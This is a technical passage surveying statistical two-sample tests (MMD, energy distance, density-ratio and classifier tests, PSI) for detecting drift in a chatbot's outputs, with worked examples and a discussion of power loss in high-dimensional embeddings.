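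But the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is weak on narrow changes, as Harchaoui, Bach and Moulines (2008) point out in *Testing for Homogeneity with Kernel Fisher Discriminant Analysis*. Suppose 0.1% of reference answers have exactly 37 words, and a new canned reply of that length now makes up 2% of all answers. The density ratio at 37 words is about 21, but the largest gap between the cumulative distributions is at most 0.02. With 1,000 answers in each sample, the gap must be about 0.06 to be significant at the 5% level. Counting the 37-word answers would reveal the change, since there would be about 1 in the reference sample and 21 in the current one.

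Two common indices compare shares in categories or bins. If p_b and p′_b are the current and reference shares of bin b, and m_b is their average, the population stability index (PSI) and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) are

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_b (p_b-p'_b)\ln\frac{p_b}{p'_b},\qquad \mathrm{JS}=\tfrac12\sum_b p_b\ln\frac{p_b}{m_b}+\tfrac12\sum_b p'_b\ln\frac{p'_b}{m_b}.$$

PSI and JS are both functions of the density ratio. PSI is the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences in the two directions, the same score that Hushchyn and Ustyuzhanin compute from their classifiers. The ratio p_b/m_b in JS is the relative density ratio at α = 0.5, so it never exceeds 2.

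In the chatbot example, broken output rose from 0.1% to 5% while answers fell from 90% to 85%. The PSI is 0.19, nearly all of it from broken output, and the JS is 0.016. If the reference sample happened to contain no broken output, PSI would be infinite, while JS would rise only to 0.018. Neither index can detect a change that happens entirely within one bin.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

MMD needs only a kernel k(x, y), a function that measures how similar two items are. If x and x̃ are independent draws from the current distribution, and y and ỹ from the reference distribution, then

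$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,\tilde x)+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,\tilde y)-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y).$$

We can calculate this by hand for short strings. We define the similarity of two three-letter strings as the share of positions where their letters match, a simple form of the Hamming kernel. The reference sample is "cat" and "car", and the current sample is "cat" and "dog".

| Pairs | Similarities | Average |
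|---|---|---|
| Within the reference sample | 1, 2/3, 2/3, 1 | 0.833 |
| Within the current sample | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.500 |
| Between the samples | 1, 0, 2/3, 0 | 0.417 |

The squared MMD is 0.833 + 0.500 − 2 × 0.417 = 0.5. To judge whether this is large, we shuffle the labels and recompute it. Two of the three ways to divide these four strings into pairs give 0.5, and the third, which puts both copies of "cat" together, gives 0.83. Every split gives a value at least as high as the original, so the p-value is 1.

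The same averages show where the samples differ. The witness function is a string's average similarity to the current sample minus its average similarity to the reference sample. It is 0.5 for "dog", −0.5 for "car" and −0.33 for "cat". "Cat" is equally common in both samples, so its density ratio is 1, but its witness value is negative because it resembles "car", which has disappeared from the current sample. MMD thus spreads each change over similar items.

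A poor kernel can miss a change. If the reference strings are "aa" and "bb" and the current ones are "ab" and "ba", the samples share no strings, but their MMD under the same kernel is exactly zero. This is because the kernel compares only how often each letter appears at each position, and in both samples each position holds "a" half the time and "b" half the time. Chen, Mustafi and colleagues (2024) explain in *(De)-regularized Maximum Mean Discrepancy Gradient Flow* that with a rich enough kernel, such as the Gaussian, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. Even then, a difference may be too small to detect in a finite sample.

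### Energy distance

Energy distance uses average distances instead of average similarities:

$$\mathcal{E}=2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x-y\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\tilde x\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert y-\tilde y\rVert.$$

In the earlier word-count example, the reference answers had 40, 42 and 44 words and the current ones had 50, 52 and 54. The average distance between the samples is 10, and the average within each sample is 1.78, counting each answer's zero distance to itself. The energy distance is therefore 20 − 1.78 − 1.78 = 16.4. For a single variable, it equals twice the area under the squared gap between the cumulative shares. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the maximum of that same gap, before squaring.

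Energy distance and MMD developed in separate fields, but *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) proves that they are the same kind of statistic. Take the kernel

$$k(x,y)=\lVert x\rVert+\lVert y\rVert-\lVert x-y\rVert.$$

When we put this kernel into the formula for squared MMD, the single-item terms cancel and the energy distance remains. Conversely, every valid kernel defines a kind of distance for which MMD is an energy distance. In the string example, if distance is the share of positions that differ, the energy distance is 0.5, the same as the squared MMD. Comparing MMD with energy distance therefore means comparing two kernels.

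### From a difference in means to a density ratio

A kernel turns each item x into a function, k(x, ·), which for a Gaussian kernel is a bump centered on x. A distribution's mean embedding is the average of these functions over the distribution, written m_p for the current data and m_p′ for the reference data. (These are not the embeddings that a neural network computes from texts.) The witness function is m_p − m_p′, and MMD is its length.

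Least-squares ratio fitting starts from the same difference. Write the modeled ratio as 1 + h, where h belongs to the space of functions that the kernel generates, and penalize the squared length of h. Up to a constant, the squared-error loss becomes

$$\tfrac12\langle h,\Sigma h\rangle-\langle h,\,m_p-m_{p'}\rangle+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert h\rVert^2,$$

where the covariance operator Σ records how much the reference data vary in each direction of that space. Setting the derivative to zero gives

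$$\hat h=(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(m_p-m_{p'}).$$

The ratio estimate is therefore the MMD witness function, reweighted to amplify differences in directions where the reference data vary little. As λ grows, λI dominates Σ, and ĥ approaches a scaled-down copy of the witness function. This relationship is looser for RuLSIF, which penalizes the coefficients of its kernel functions rather than h itself.

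For the chatbot, if the kernel is 1 when two outputs show the same behavior and 0 otherwise, Σ has the reference shares on its diagonal. Each entry of ĥ is then the change in a behavior's share divided by the sum of its reference share and λ.

| Penalty λ | ĥ for answers | ĥ for broken output | Part of the score from broken output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.056 | 49 | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | −0.055 | 4.5 | 99% |
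| 1 | −0.026 | 0.049 | 65% |
| Very large (MMD) | proportional to −0.050 | proportional to 0.049 | 49% |

MMD gives about equal weight to a 5-point fall in ordinary answers and a 4.9-point rise in broken output. The unpenalized density ratio gives almost all the weight to the broken output, because such output was so rare before.

The score in this table is the basis of DrMMD, the (de)-regularized MMD of Chen and colleagues:

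$$\mathrm{DrMMD}=(1+\lambda)\,\big\lVert(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(m_p-m_{p'})\big\rVert^2.$$

As λ goes to zero, this approaches the χ² divergence, which is twice the Pearson divergence. As λ grows without limit, it approaches the squared MMD. We can see the difference by splitting r − 1 into patterns e_i, from broad to fine, with coefficients c_i. The kernel assigns each pattern a weight ρ_i, which shrinks toward zero as the patterns become finer. Then

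$$\chi^2=\sum_i c_i^2,\qquad \mathrm{MMD}^2=\sum_i\rho_i c_i^2,\qquad \mathrm{DrMMD}=(1+\lambda)\sum_i\frac{\rho_i}{\rho_i+\lambda}c_i^2.$$

If a broad pattern has weight 0.5 and a fine one 0.005, MMD counts the broad one 100 times as heavily, while DrMMD with λ = 0.01 counts it only about three times as heavily. But a small λ makes the score noisier, because sampling error in thousands of fine patterns enters it at nearly full weight.

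Harchaoui and colleagues had already built a test on this kind of weighting, using a covariance pooled from both samples. They calculated its power in large samples when a ripple is added to a uniform distribution. MMD had high power for the slowest ripple but lost most of it for faster ones. Their test kept some power for a ripple as long as the penalty was no larger than the kernel's weight for that ripple. When the samples are the same size, their method is also equivalent to a simple classifier, a regression that predicts −1 for items from one sample and +1 for items from the other.

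### Classifier two-sample tests

A classifier two-sample test checks whether a classifier can tell the two samples apart. Lopez-Paz and Oquab label the items by sample, shuffle them, train a classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier has a 50% chance of labeling each of the N held-out items correctly. Its accuracy then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1/(2√N), so the test doesn't need to retrain the classifier on shuffled labels.

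They ran such a test on research papers from the NIPS machine-learning conference, comparing five pairs of topics with 138 to 394 held-out papers per pair. A small neural network detected the difference every time. MMD computed over all pairs of papers had power between 0.88 and 1, while a faster version that uses fewer of those pairs had power as low as 0.24. On photographs of facial expressions, the classifier and the full MMD both had power above 0.99. So the classifier had a large advantage only over the faster version.

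The classifier can also show an operator which items look most typical of the new period. If it is calibrated, meaning that 80% of the items it scores at 0.8 really are current, its odds equal the density ratio when the samples are equally large. With n current and n′ reference items, the sample sizes add a constant:

$$\ln\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)}=\ln\frac{p(x)}{p'(x)}+\ln\frac{n}{n'}.$$

Suppose the chatbot's operator has 1,000 current outputs and 10,000 reference outputs. Broken output appears 50 times in the current sample and 10 times in the reference sample, so f is 50/60 and the odds are 5. Dividing by n/n′ = 0.1 recovers the ratio of 50. Calibration matters for estimating the ratio but not for accuracy. With samples of equal size, an overconfident classifier that doubled every log-odds value would assign the same labels but imply a ratio of 2,500 instead of 50.

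Accuracy is a poor score for detecting rare changes. Even the best possible classifier would be only 52.5% accurate on the chatbot's change, so by Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula, a test at the 5% significance level needs about 2,500 held-out outputs to detect the change 80% of the time. If the operator instead counted broken outputs in samples of just 200 each, they would expect about ten now and none before, a difference that would rarely arise by chance.

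*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) explains that accuracy tests have low power because they can't use the training items in the final score and because accuracy moves in discrete steps. Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019), in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, use the classifier's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no labels. Their statistic approximates the likelihood ratio test, so in large samples it should not lose the information that accuracy discards. But Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, show that when two Gaussians differ only in their means, the accuracy of a linear classifier gives a test whose power improves at the best possible rate.

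### Turning the density ratio into a test

*A Density Ratio Approach to Two-Sample Test* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues, 2010) fits the density ratio by least squares and uses the resulting Pearson divergence as the score in a permutation test. This least-squares two-sample test refits the ratio and recomputes the divergence after every shuffle. The p-value is the share of all divergences, including the original, that are at least as large as the original.

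If the items are interchangeable, this controls the false alarm rate even when the ratio estimate is poor, though a poor estimate reduces the test's power. Sugiyama and colleagues found that their test missed fewer changes overall than a leading method of the time but raised slightly more false alarms. They too kept the smaller of the p-values from the two directions. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, suggest using the average or the maximum of the two divergences as a single score. Recomputing that score for every shuffle keeps the false alarm rate under control.

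Yamada and colleagues compared the ratio test with MMD and found that the better test depended on the dataset. On the "banana" dataset, MMD missed the change 80% of the time, compared with 2% for the ratio test at α = 0.5. On a diabetes dataset, MMD missed it 38% of the time, compared with 47% for the ratio test. The ratio test also raised somewhat more false alarms on most of the ten datasets.

The ratio test takes more computation because it needs a new fit for every shuffle. With 1,000 shuffles, both directions and the 125 cross-validation fits per ratio described earlier, it solves about 250,000 linear systems. An operator can avoid most of this computation by choosing the kernel width and penalty beforehand on separate data. But choosing them on the original split and reusing them for the shuffles favors the original split and can cause extra false alarms.

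Even one fit can take a lot of computation. With 1,000 items per sample and a kernel on every current item, building the matrix Ĥ takes about 2 billion multiplications, compared with about 20 million for 100 kernels. MMD needs about 4 million operations per shuffle, since it computes all the similarities once and then only regroups and adds them. A ratio test that needs less computation fits the ratio on half the data and shuffles only the labels of the other half. This takes one fit but leaves fewer items for the test.

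### Broad shifts and rare behavior

The Pearson divergence belongs to a family called f-divergences. Each member averages some function f of the density ratio under the reference distribution:

$$D_f=\int f\big(r(x)\big)\,p'(x)\,dx.$$

The f-divergence is the Pearson divergence when f(r) = ½(r − 1)², the total variation distance when f(r) = ½|r − 1|, and PSI when f(r) = (r − 1) ln r. Kanamori, Suzuki and Sugiyama (2010) used estimated density ratios to build two-sample tests from f-divergences in *f-divergence estimation and two-sample homogeneity test under semiparametric density-ratio models*. Ribero and colleagues later did so with a kernel estimate of the ratio, 1 + ĥ, and compared the resulting tests with MMD and DrMMD.

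In their first experiment, they added smooth ripples to a uniform distribution in one and two dimensions and drew 500 points per sample. MMD had the highest power there. In the second, they added a very narrow bump to an exponential distribution and drew 1,000 points per sample. This setup is a standard benchmark for finding new particles in physics data. At the largest size they plot, the bump holds about 5% of the data in a range where the reference distribution has less than 0.1%, much like the chatbot's broken output. DrMMD had the highest power of the individual tests at every bump size, reaching 0.96. MMD had low power for small bumps. A third statistic, KALE, a regularized Kullback-Leibler divergence, did well on small bumps but stopped improving as they grew.

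An operator rarely knows which kind of change to expect. Ribero and colleagues therefore combine the tests into one, called f-Agg, while keeping the overall false alarm rate at 5%. On the ripples, f-Agg came second to MMD. This is good evidence for combining tests, but the data had only one or two dimensions, far fewer than a text embedding.

Theory also supports adding covariance information. Hagrass, Sriperumbudur and Li (2022), in *Spectral Regularized Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, prove that the usual MMD test is not minimax optimal, meaning that another test can guarantee detection of smaller differences with the same amount of data. A version that weights by the covariance is optimal, and it also did better in their experiments. *Minimax Optimal Kernel Two-Sample Tests with Random Features* (2025) develops this approach with random features, which save computation by replacing the full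 kernel with a limited number of random coordinates. Ribero and colleagues cite a proof that MMD is minimax optimal for smooth ripples. Both results can hold because they concern different classes of change and measure the size of a change differently.

| Score | Detects best | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Broad shifts in one number | Narrow bumps, changes in anything else |
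| PSI | Categories that were rare before | Changes within a bin |
| Jensen–Shannon | Changes in common categories | Very rare categories, changes within a bin |
| MMD, energy distance | Broad, smooth shifts | Rare or narrow changes |
| DrMMD, density-ratio divergences | Narrow changes where reference data are scarce | Small broad shifts, if the penalty is too weak |
| Classifier accuracy | Changes that affect many items | Rare new behavior |

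A test with high power can detect differences that don't matter. Ribero and colleagues trained an image classifier, made it forget ten training images, and compared it with models retrained without those images. MMD and DrMMD detected a difference every time, but they also did so between two sets of retrained models that differed only in batch size, a routine training setting. The researchers then used a three-sample test, which checks whether the altered model is closer to the retrained models or to the original. This test never flagged the retrained models, and it flagged three of the four simple forgetting methods every time. An operator with samples from both an approved version and a known faulty one could use the same test to check which one the current outputs resemble more.

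## How much statistical power is lost in high dimensions?

A text embedding can have a thousand coordinates, and most of them may have nothing to do with a given change. To see how much these extra coordinates reduce a test's power, suppose both samples come from Gaussian distributions with variance 1 in each of d coordinates, and the two means are a distance δ apart in a direction the analyst doesn't know. The test uses the squared distance between the two sample means.

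With n items per sample, chance alone gives each coordinate of the difference a variance of 2/n. If we multiply the squared distance by n/2, it averages d when nothing has changed, with a standard deviation of √(2d). A test at the 5% level therefore raises an alarm above roughly d + 1.645√(2d). A real shift adds nδ²/2 to the average. Power reaches about 50% when this addition equals the margin 1.645√(2d), which gives

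$$n\approx\frac{3.29\sqrt{2d}}{\delta^2}.$$

For δ = 0.5, the formula gives about 60 items per sample at d = 10 and about 590 at d = 1,000. The exact answer at d = 10 is nearer 75, because the normal approximation is rough with so few coordinates. Reaching 80% power at d = 1,000 takes about 920 items per sample.

The √d comes from the coordinates that don't shift, each of which adds noise to the squared distance. The test can subtract the average of that noise, which is known, but the fluctuations around the average remain, and d independent fluctuations add up to √d times the size of one. The shift doesn't grow with d, so a hundred times as many coordinates require ten times as much data. An analyst who knew the direction of the shift could ignore the other coordinates and would need only 22 items per sample, however large d was.

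### Kernel and distance tests pay the same price

Some statisticians believed that MMD and energy distance escaped this problem. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, traced the belief partly to how researchers had set up their simulations. Researchers studying the effect of dimension must choose how the difference between the distributions changes as they add coordinates, and two earlier papers made different choices without justifying them. In one, the mean moved from the origin to (1, 1, …, 1) and power hardly depended on dimension, while in the other it moved to (1, 0, …, 0) and power fell quickly as dimension increased.

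In the first simulation, every coordinate shifts, so each added coordinate provides more evidence of drift. The squared shift δ² equals d, and by the formula above the required sample size falls as d grows. For a fair comparison across dimensions, Reddi and colleagues propose holding the Kullback-Leibler divergence constant, which for these Gaussians is δ²/2. The shift to (1, 0, …, 0) meets that condition, unlike the shift to (1, 1, …, 1). With the divergence held constant, the power of MMD fell with dimension at every kernel width they tried. This held for Gaussians with different means, for Gaussians that differed in the variance of one coordinate, and for the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution.

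Their formula for the Gaussian kernel shows the effect of its width γ. If both distributions have variance σ² in every coordinate,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\approx\frac{\delta^2}{\gamma^2\,(1+2\sigma^2/\gamma^2)^{d/2+1}}.$$

A common rule sets the kernel bandwidth γ to the median distance between items, which here is proportional to σ√d. MMD² then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d. For δ = 0.5, σ = 1 and γ = √d, MMD² falls from about 0.008 at d = 10 to 0.00009 at d = 1,000. With a much narrower kernel, it shrinks exponentially as d grows. The median rule worked best in this example but poorly for the Laplace distributions, where a wider kernel had more power.

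The sampling noise in MMD² also shrinks, but only like 1/√d, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls like 1/√d, as it does for the distance between means. A second source of the mistaken belief is a well-known theorem that bounds the error in estimating MMD² by a quantity that doesn't depend on dimension. Because MMD² itself shrinks as dimension grows, an error of 0.001 that is small compared with an MMD² of 0.008 is large compared with one of 0.00009.

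These tests also detect fewer kinds of change in high dimensions. The squared distance between two items is a sum over many coordinates, so it stays close to its average, which depends only on the means and the total variance. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) shows that the usual energy distance therefore detects only differences in means and total variance in high dimensions. *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion for MMD and energy distance with small or medium samples. These tests will probably miss a change in which two coordinates of an embedding become strongly correlated but keep the same means and variances. The energy test can detect any change in a single coordinate's distribution if it sums absolute differences instead of using Euclidean distance, but it still can't detect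 a change in how coordinates vary together.

### Do real data have that many dimensions?

A shift in the mean is a favorable case. If the two densities can differ in any smooth way, the amount of data needed grows much faster than √d. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) cites a result that the smallest difference a permutation test can detect shrinks like n^(−2s/(4s+d)), where n is the sample size and s measures how smooth the densities are. With s = 2, halving that difference takes about 5 times as much data in one dimension, 128 times as much in 20 dimensions, and 2²⁵² times as much in 1,000.

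Real data usually vary in far fewer ways than they have coordinates. This matters because monitoring would be hopeless if the d above were the number of coordinates in an embedding. In *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data*, Cheng and Xie (2021) object that Reddi and colleagues' argument leaves out this low-dimensional structure. They prove that if the data lie on a smooth low-dimensional surface, a kernel test's power depends on the surface's dimension and not on the number of coordinates. Their guarantee requires more data than the rate above implies, though they conjecture that this faster rate also holds.

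They demonstrated the result by rotating an image of a handwritten "8", using a different distribution of angles between 0 and 90 degrees for each of the two samples. The test's power stayed about the same as the images grew from 10 × 10 to 40 × 40 pixels, or from 100 to 1,600 coordinates. The comparison is fair by Reddi and colleagues' standard because each angle produces one image, so the divergence between the two samples is the same at every resolution.

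The two results are consistent if we count noisy directions instead of coordinates. In the Gaussian calculation, if direction i has variance v_i, then √(2d) becomes √(2Σv_i²). Suppose an embedding has 1,000 coordinates, with a standard deviation of 1 in 20 directions. If the standard deviation in the other 980 directions is 0.1, detecting a shift of 0.5 half the time takes about 83 items per sample. If the standard deviation in those 980 directions is 0.5, it takes about 170, and if it is 1, it takes the earlier figure of 590.

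Cheng and Xie's theory similarly requires the noise per coordinate to stay below a constant times γ/√m, where m is the number of coordinates. When they added moderate noise to the pixels, power held up at most kernel widths but dropped at the narrowest. A kernel narrower than the median rule suggests can still be the better choice. In one trial with about 6,000 images of digits per sample, they changed 2.5% of one sample to a particular style of "1", and a kernel about a quarter of the median-rule width separated the samples more clearly.

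The objection is right about images of a rotating digit, but it may not apply as well to a chatbot's traffic, which varies in topic, language, length and tone all at once. An operator can check by computing the variances v_i on the reference sample.

### When the two samples barely overlap

Density ratios have a different problem when a change is large, which *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) calls the density chasm. A classifier trained to separate the two samples can be almost perfectly accurate and still estimate the ratio very poorly. In the paper's experiments, this happened when the Kullback-Leibler divergence exceeded about 20 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms).

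In high dimensions, small shifts can add up to a large divergence. If each of 1,000 independent coordinates shifts by 0.2 standard deviations, δ² is 40 and the divergence is 20 nats. The best possible classifier then mislabels fewer than one item in 1,000. For a typical current item, the density ratio is around e²⁰, or 485 million, so a reference sample of a few thousand contains no similar items. A classifier that estimated the ratio at 100,000 would make hardly any more mistakes, so training can't correct the estimate.

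Adding data improves the estimate very slowly. Rhodes and colleagues compared a Gaussian with a standard deviation of one millionth to one with a standard deviation of 1. Their model had the correct form and only one unknown parameter. Even with 10,000 samples, the estimate was far off, and the amount of data needed grew exponentially as the error fell linearly.

Their solution is to build a chain of intermediate datasets, which they call waymarks, and estimate the ratio between each pair of neighbors. If p₀ is the current distribution and p_m the reference distribution,

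$$\frac{p_0(x)}{p_m(x)}=\frac{p_0(x)}{p_1(x)}\cdot\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)}\cdots\frac{p_{m-1}(x)}{p_m(x)}.$$

To make waymark k, the method pairs current items with reference items at random and blends each pair:

$$x_k=\sqrt{1-\alpha_k^2}\;x_0+\alpha_k x_m,$$

where α_k rises from 0 to 1. For discrete data, it takes some coordinates from one item and the rest from the other. A classifier then learns each intermediate ratio, usually with most of its network shared across the chain. In the example above, ten equal steps between the two means would reduce the divergence from 20 nats to 0.2 per step, which makes each step a hard classification problem and so an informative one.

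In the one-number example, the chain gave a better estimate with 100 samples than the single ratio gave with 100,000. On correlated Gaussians with 320 coordinates, the chain accurately estimated a divergence of 80 nats, while single-ratio estimates became badly inaccurate above 20 nats. One weakness is that each classifier is trained on its own part of the chain but must score items from anywhere on it. Rhodes and colleagues saw no harm from this in their experiments but had no theory to explain why.

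Later methods build the bridge differently. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) replaces the separate two-way classifiers with a single multi-class one. *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) adds random noise to the blended points so they cover more of the space between the samples. *A Minimum Variance Path Principle* (2026) belongs to a group of methods that use a continuous path and add up the rate of change of the log density along it.

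The relative density ratio handles the same problem by capping its value. When two Gaussians with variance 1 have means 8 apart, the plain ratio at the center of the current data is e³², or about 79 trillion, while the relative ratio at α = 0.5 is 2. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) uses this example and finds the relative ratio more robust where data are scarce, though its estimates still contain errors. But because the capped score levels off, shifts of 8 and 80 look the same.

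This hardly matters for an alarm, because almost any test can detect a change that large. An operator needs a bridge only to measure the size of a large change or to reweight old data to match new data. Neither the cap nor the bridge helps much with a small shift hidden among many noisy coordinates, where the true ratio is already close to 1 and the difficulty is detecting the shift at all.

### Reducing the number of coordinates

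Comparing fewer coordinates recovers the lost power only if the remaining coordinates contain most of the change. The Gaussian example, with d = 1,000 and δ = 0.5, shows how much this condition matters.

| What the test compares | Items per sample for 50% power |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 coordinates | 590 |
| 10 random directions | 5,900 |
| 10 directions that hold half of δ² | 120 |
| The one correct direction | 22 |

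Projecting the data onto ten random directions removes most of the noise, but on average it also removes 99% of the squared shift, so the test needs ten times as much data as before. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, helps only if the drift lies in those directions.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared such reductions on small images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10). They simulated many kinds of shift, including noise, rotation, adversarial changes and missing classes, and counted how often each method detected them. For the first five rows below, they ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each coordinate and divided the 5% threshold by the number of coordinates.

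| Representation | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| 32 principal components | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| 32 random projections | 27% | 55% | 68% |
| 32 outputs of an untrained neural encoder | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| 10 class probabilities from an image classifier | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Classifier trained to separate the two samples | 21% | 51% | 67% |

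The class probabilities did best at all three sample sizes. They come from a classifier that had already learned, from tens of thousands of labeled images, which features matter for recognizing the object. The classifier in the last row had to learn from the samples what had changed, and it did badly with 100 images or fewer. With MMD as the test, the untrained encoder did best, with 61% at 1,000 images, against 55% for raw pixels and 50% for class probabilities. The best representation therefore depends on the test as well as on the change.

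These percentages average over easy and hard shifts. The test on class probabilities detected the largest image distortions 97% of the time with 1,000 images, but faint noise only 10% of the time, even with 10,000. The tests also found an unplanned difference between MNIST's training and test images, which did not harm the classifier. Rabanser and colleagues traced it to sixes drawn at slightly different angles.

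More recent studies often use a pretrained model's internal features. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) takes them from just before a classifier's final layer. *When to Trust a PFN* includes MMD and tests on class probabilities and embeddings among its 15 baselines. Half of its 14 datasets consist of features from pretrained image and text models.

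### Learning what to compare

If no existing representation suits the change, a neural network can learn one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, use the kernel

$$k(x,y)=\big[(1-\epsilon)\,\kappa(\phi(x),\phi(y))+\epsilon\big]\,q(x,y),$$

where φ is a neural network that extracts features, and κ and q are Gaussian kernels on the features and on the original data. They split each sample in two. On the first part, they train the network to maximize MMD² divided by its standard deviation, which in large samples maximizes power. On the second part, they fix the kernel and run an ordinary permutation test.

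The deep kernel greatly increased power on images. One experiment compared real handwritten digits with digits produced by a generative model. With 400 images per sample, the deep kernel had a power of 0.996, compared with 0.36 for a Gaussian kernel of optimized width and 0.65 for a test based on classifier accuracy. Another experiment compared CIFAR-10 photographs with a later collection meant to match them, using about 1,000 images from each set for training and about 1,000 more from each for testing. The deep kernel had a power of 0.74, compared with 0.32 for the Gaussian kernel and 0.45 for classifier accuracy. On particle-physics data with only four coordinates, the deep kernel was barely better than the Gaussian one, with a power of 0.40 against 0.38 at 3,000 items per sample.

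Training uses up data that could have gone into the test. In the 1,000-coordinate Gaussian example, an analyst could estimate the direction of the shift from half the data and test along that direction with the other half. The estimated direction is mostly noise, and the procedure needs about 850 items per sample for 50% power, compared with 590 for the simple test without training. Training helps only when the data have structure that the network can use, as images do.

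Liu and colleagues derive how to divide N items between training and testing, assuming training goes perfectly. The number used for training should grow like (N√log N)^(3/4). Ignoring an unknown constant, that is 37% of 1,000 items but only 14% of 100,000, so most of a large monitoring sample should go to testing. *A Two-Sample Test of Text Generation Similarity* (2025), which compares texts by their entropy under language models fitted to them, recovers some of the lost power by splitting the data several times and combining the p-values. *DUAL* (2025) keeps a single split but uses the training data to learn several different kernels, which makes the test sensitive to more kinds of change.

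An operator can sometimes avoid losing power to sample splitting by training the kernel on other data, such as outputs from two older versions of the model, and using the whole current sample for the test. But a kernel trained on last year's update will be sensitive to the kind of change that update caused, and may be less sensitive to the next change if it is different.

### Power with language-model embeddings

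A learned kernel can be unnecessary if a good embedding already captures the differences between texts. *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* (2026) converts texts into vectors with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small embedding model, and tests whether two sets of texts differ in distribution. With 1,500 texts, simple, optimized and deep kernels all had a power of about 0.83 on simulated differences in oncology notes, with false alarm rates near 6%.

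Some differences are easy to detect in an embedding. In *ASK-NN*, Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) compared scientific abstracts written by people with abstracts written by GPT-4, using multilingual-e5-large embeddings. Most of the tests they ran, including MMD, rarely missed the difference at moderate sample sizes. Their own test counts how often a reference item's nearest neighbors are also reference items. When they set its threshold with a normal approximation, its false alarm rate on these embeddings strayed from 5%. Setting the threshold by shuffling the labels, as in a permutation test, fixed this. An operator who relies on this kind of approximation should therefore check it against a permutation test.

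Zakharov and colleagues also ran simulations with 250 items per sample and between 2 and 2,500 coordinates. When they kept the size of a mean shift fixed, MMD and a classical test of means had the most power. By the Gaussian calculation, the smallest shift a test of means can detect half the time rises from about 0.2 to about 1 over that range. Their test did best when the variance changed, and its power stayed high at every d tested. But they changed the variance of every coordinate, so the divergence grew with d, much as it does for a shift to (1, 1, …, 1). The result therefore doesn't show that the test would find a change in only a few coordinates.

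The choice of embedding can matter more than the choice of test. *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text* (2026) studies a related problem, whether a text is associated with an outcome after accounting for another text. The researchers simulated outcomes from one model's embeddings, then ran the tests with various combinations of embeddings. With 5,000 cases and a yes-or-no outcome, tests that included the right embeddings had power between 55% and 97%, while tests without them did no better and often did worse. In a second simulation, tests that added surplus embeddings to the right one still controlled the false alarm rate but needed a larger sample to reach full power. The √d calculation suggests that surplus embeddings would have the same effect on the sample size needed for two-sample tests.

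These embedding experiments used kernels and nearest neighbors rather than a density-ratio score, so they are not evidence about RuLSIF. They also compare quite different kinds of text. An update to a hosted model may change its answers far less than replacing a human author with GPT-4 does. Power also depends on answer length and the share of prompts affected.

### What a compressed representation cannot show

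If a representation gives every item its own distinct value, it preserves the density ratio exactly, as *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* notes for one-to-one maps. Most useful representations merge some items. If φ(x) is the compressed version of x, the ratio after compression is an average over everything that φ merges:

$$r_\phi(z)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p'}\big[r(x)\mid\phi(x)=z\big].$$

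When an embedding gives different answers the same vector, it averages their density ratios, and opposite changes can cancel. Suppose a medical chatbot recommends 5 mg of a drug in 10% of its reference answers and 50 mg in another 10%. After an update, the shares are 1% and 19%, so the density ratios are 0.1 and 1.9. If both answers have the same vector, their combined share is 20% in both periods and the ratio is 1. No test on those vectors can detect the change, however large the samples are. If the two vectors are close but not identical, a test can detect the change in principle but may need an enormous sample.

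Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are easy to construct. They speculate that these cases are very rare unless someone tries to cause them, and they don't offer their method as a defense against an adversary. This matters for an outside auditor, because a provider who knew which embedding the auditor used could look for changes that the embedding doesn't capture.

The deep kernel includes a Gaussian kernel q on the original data, so it can still distinguish two inputs that the network φ has merged. This guarantees that the test will eventually detect any difference in those inputs, but for merged pairs it relies on a simple kernel in the original high-dimensional space, where power is low. If the inputs are already embeddings, q can't recover information lost in producing them.

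A more practical safeguard is to test several representations that discard different information, such as an embedding, the answer's length and the numbers it contains. In the 1,000-coordinate Gaussian example, running five tests at the 1% level instead of one at 5% keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below 5% and raises the required sample from 590 to about 830. The increase is modest and worthwhile if one of the other four representations shows a change that the first one can't.

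## How can a monitor test continuously without constant false alarms?

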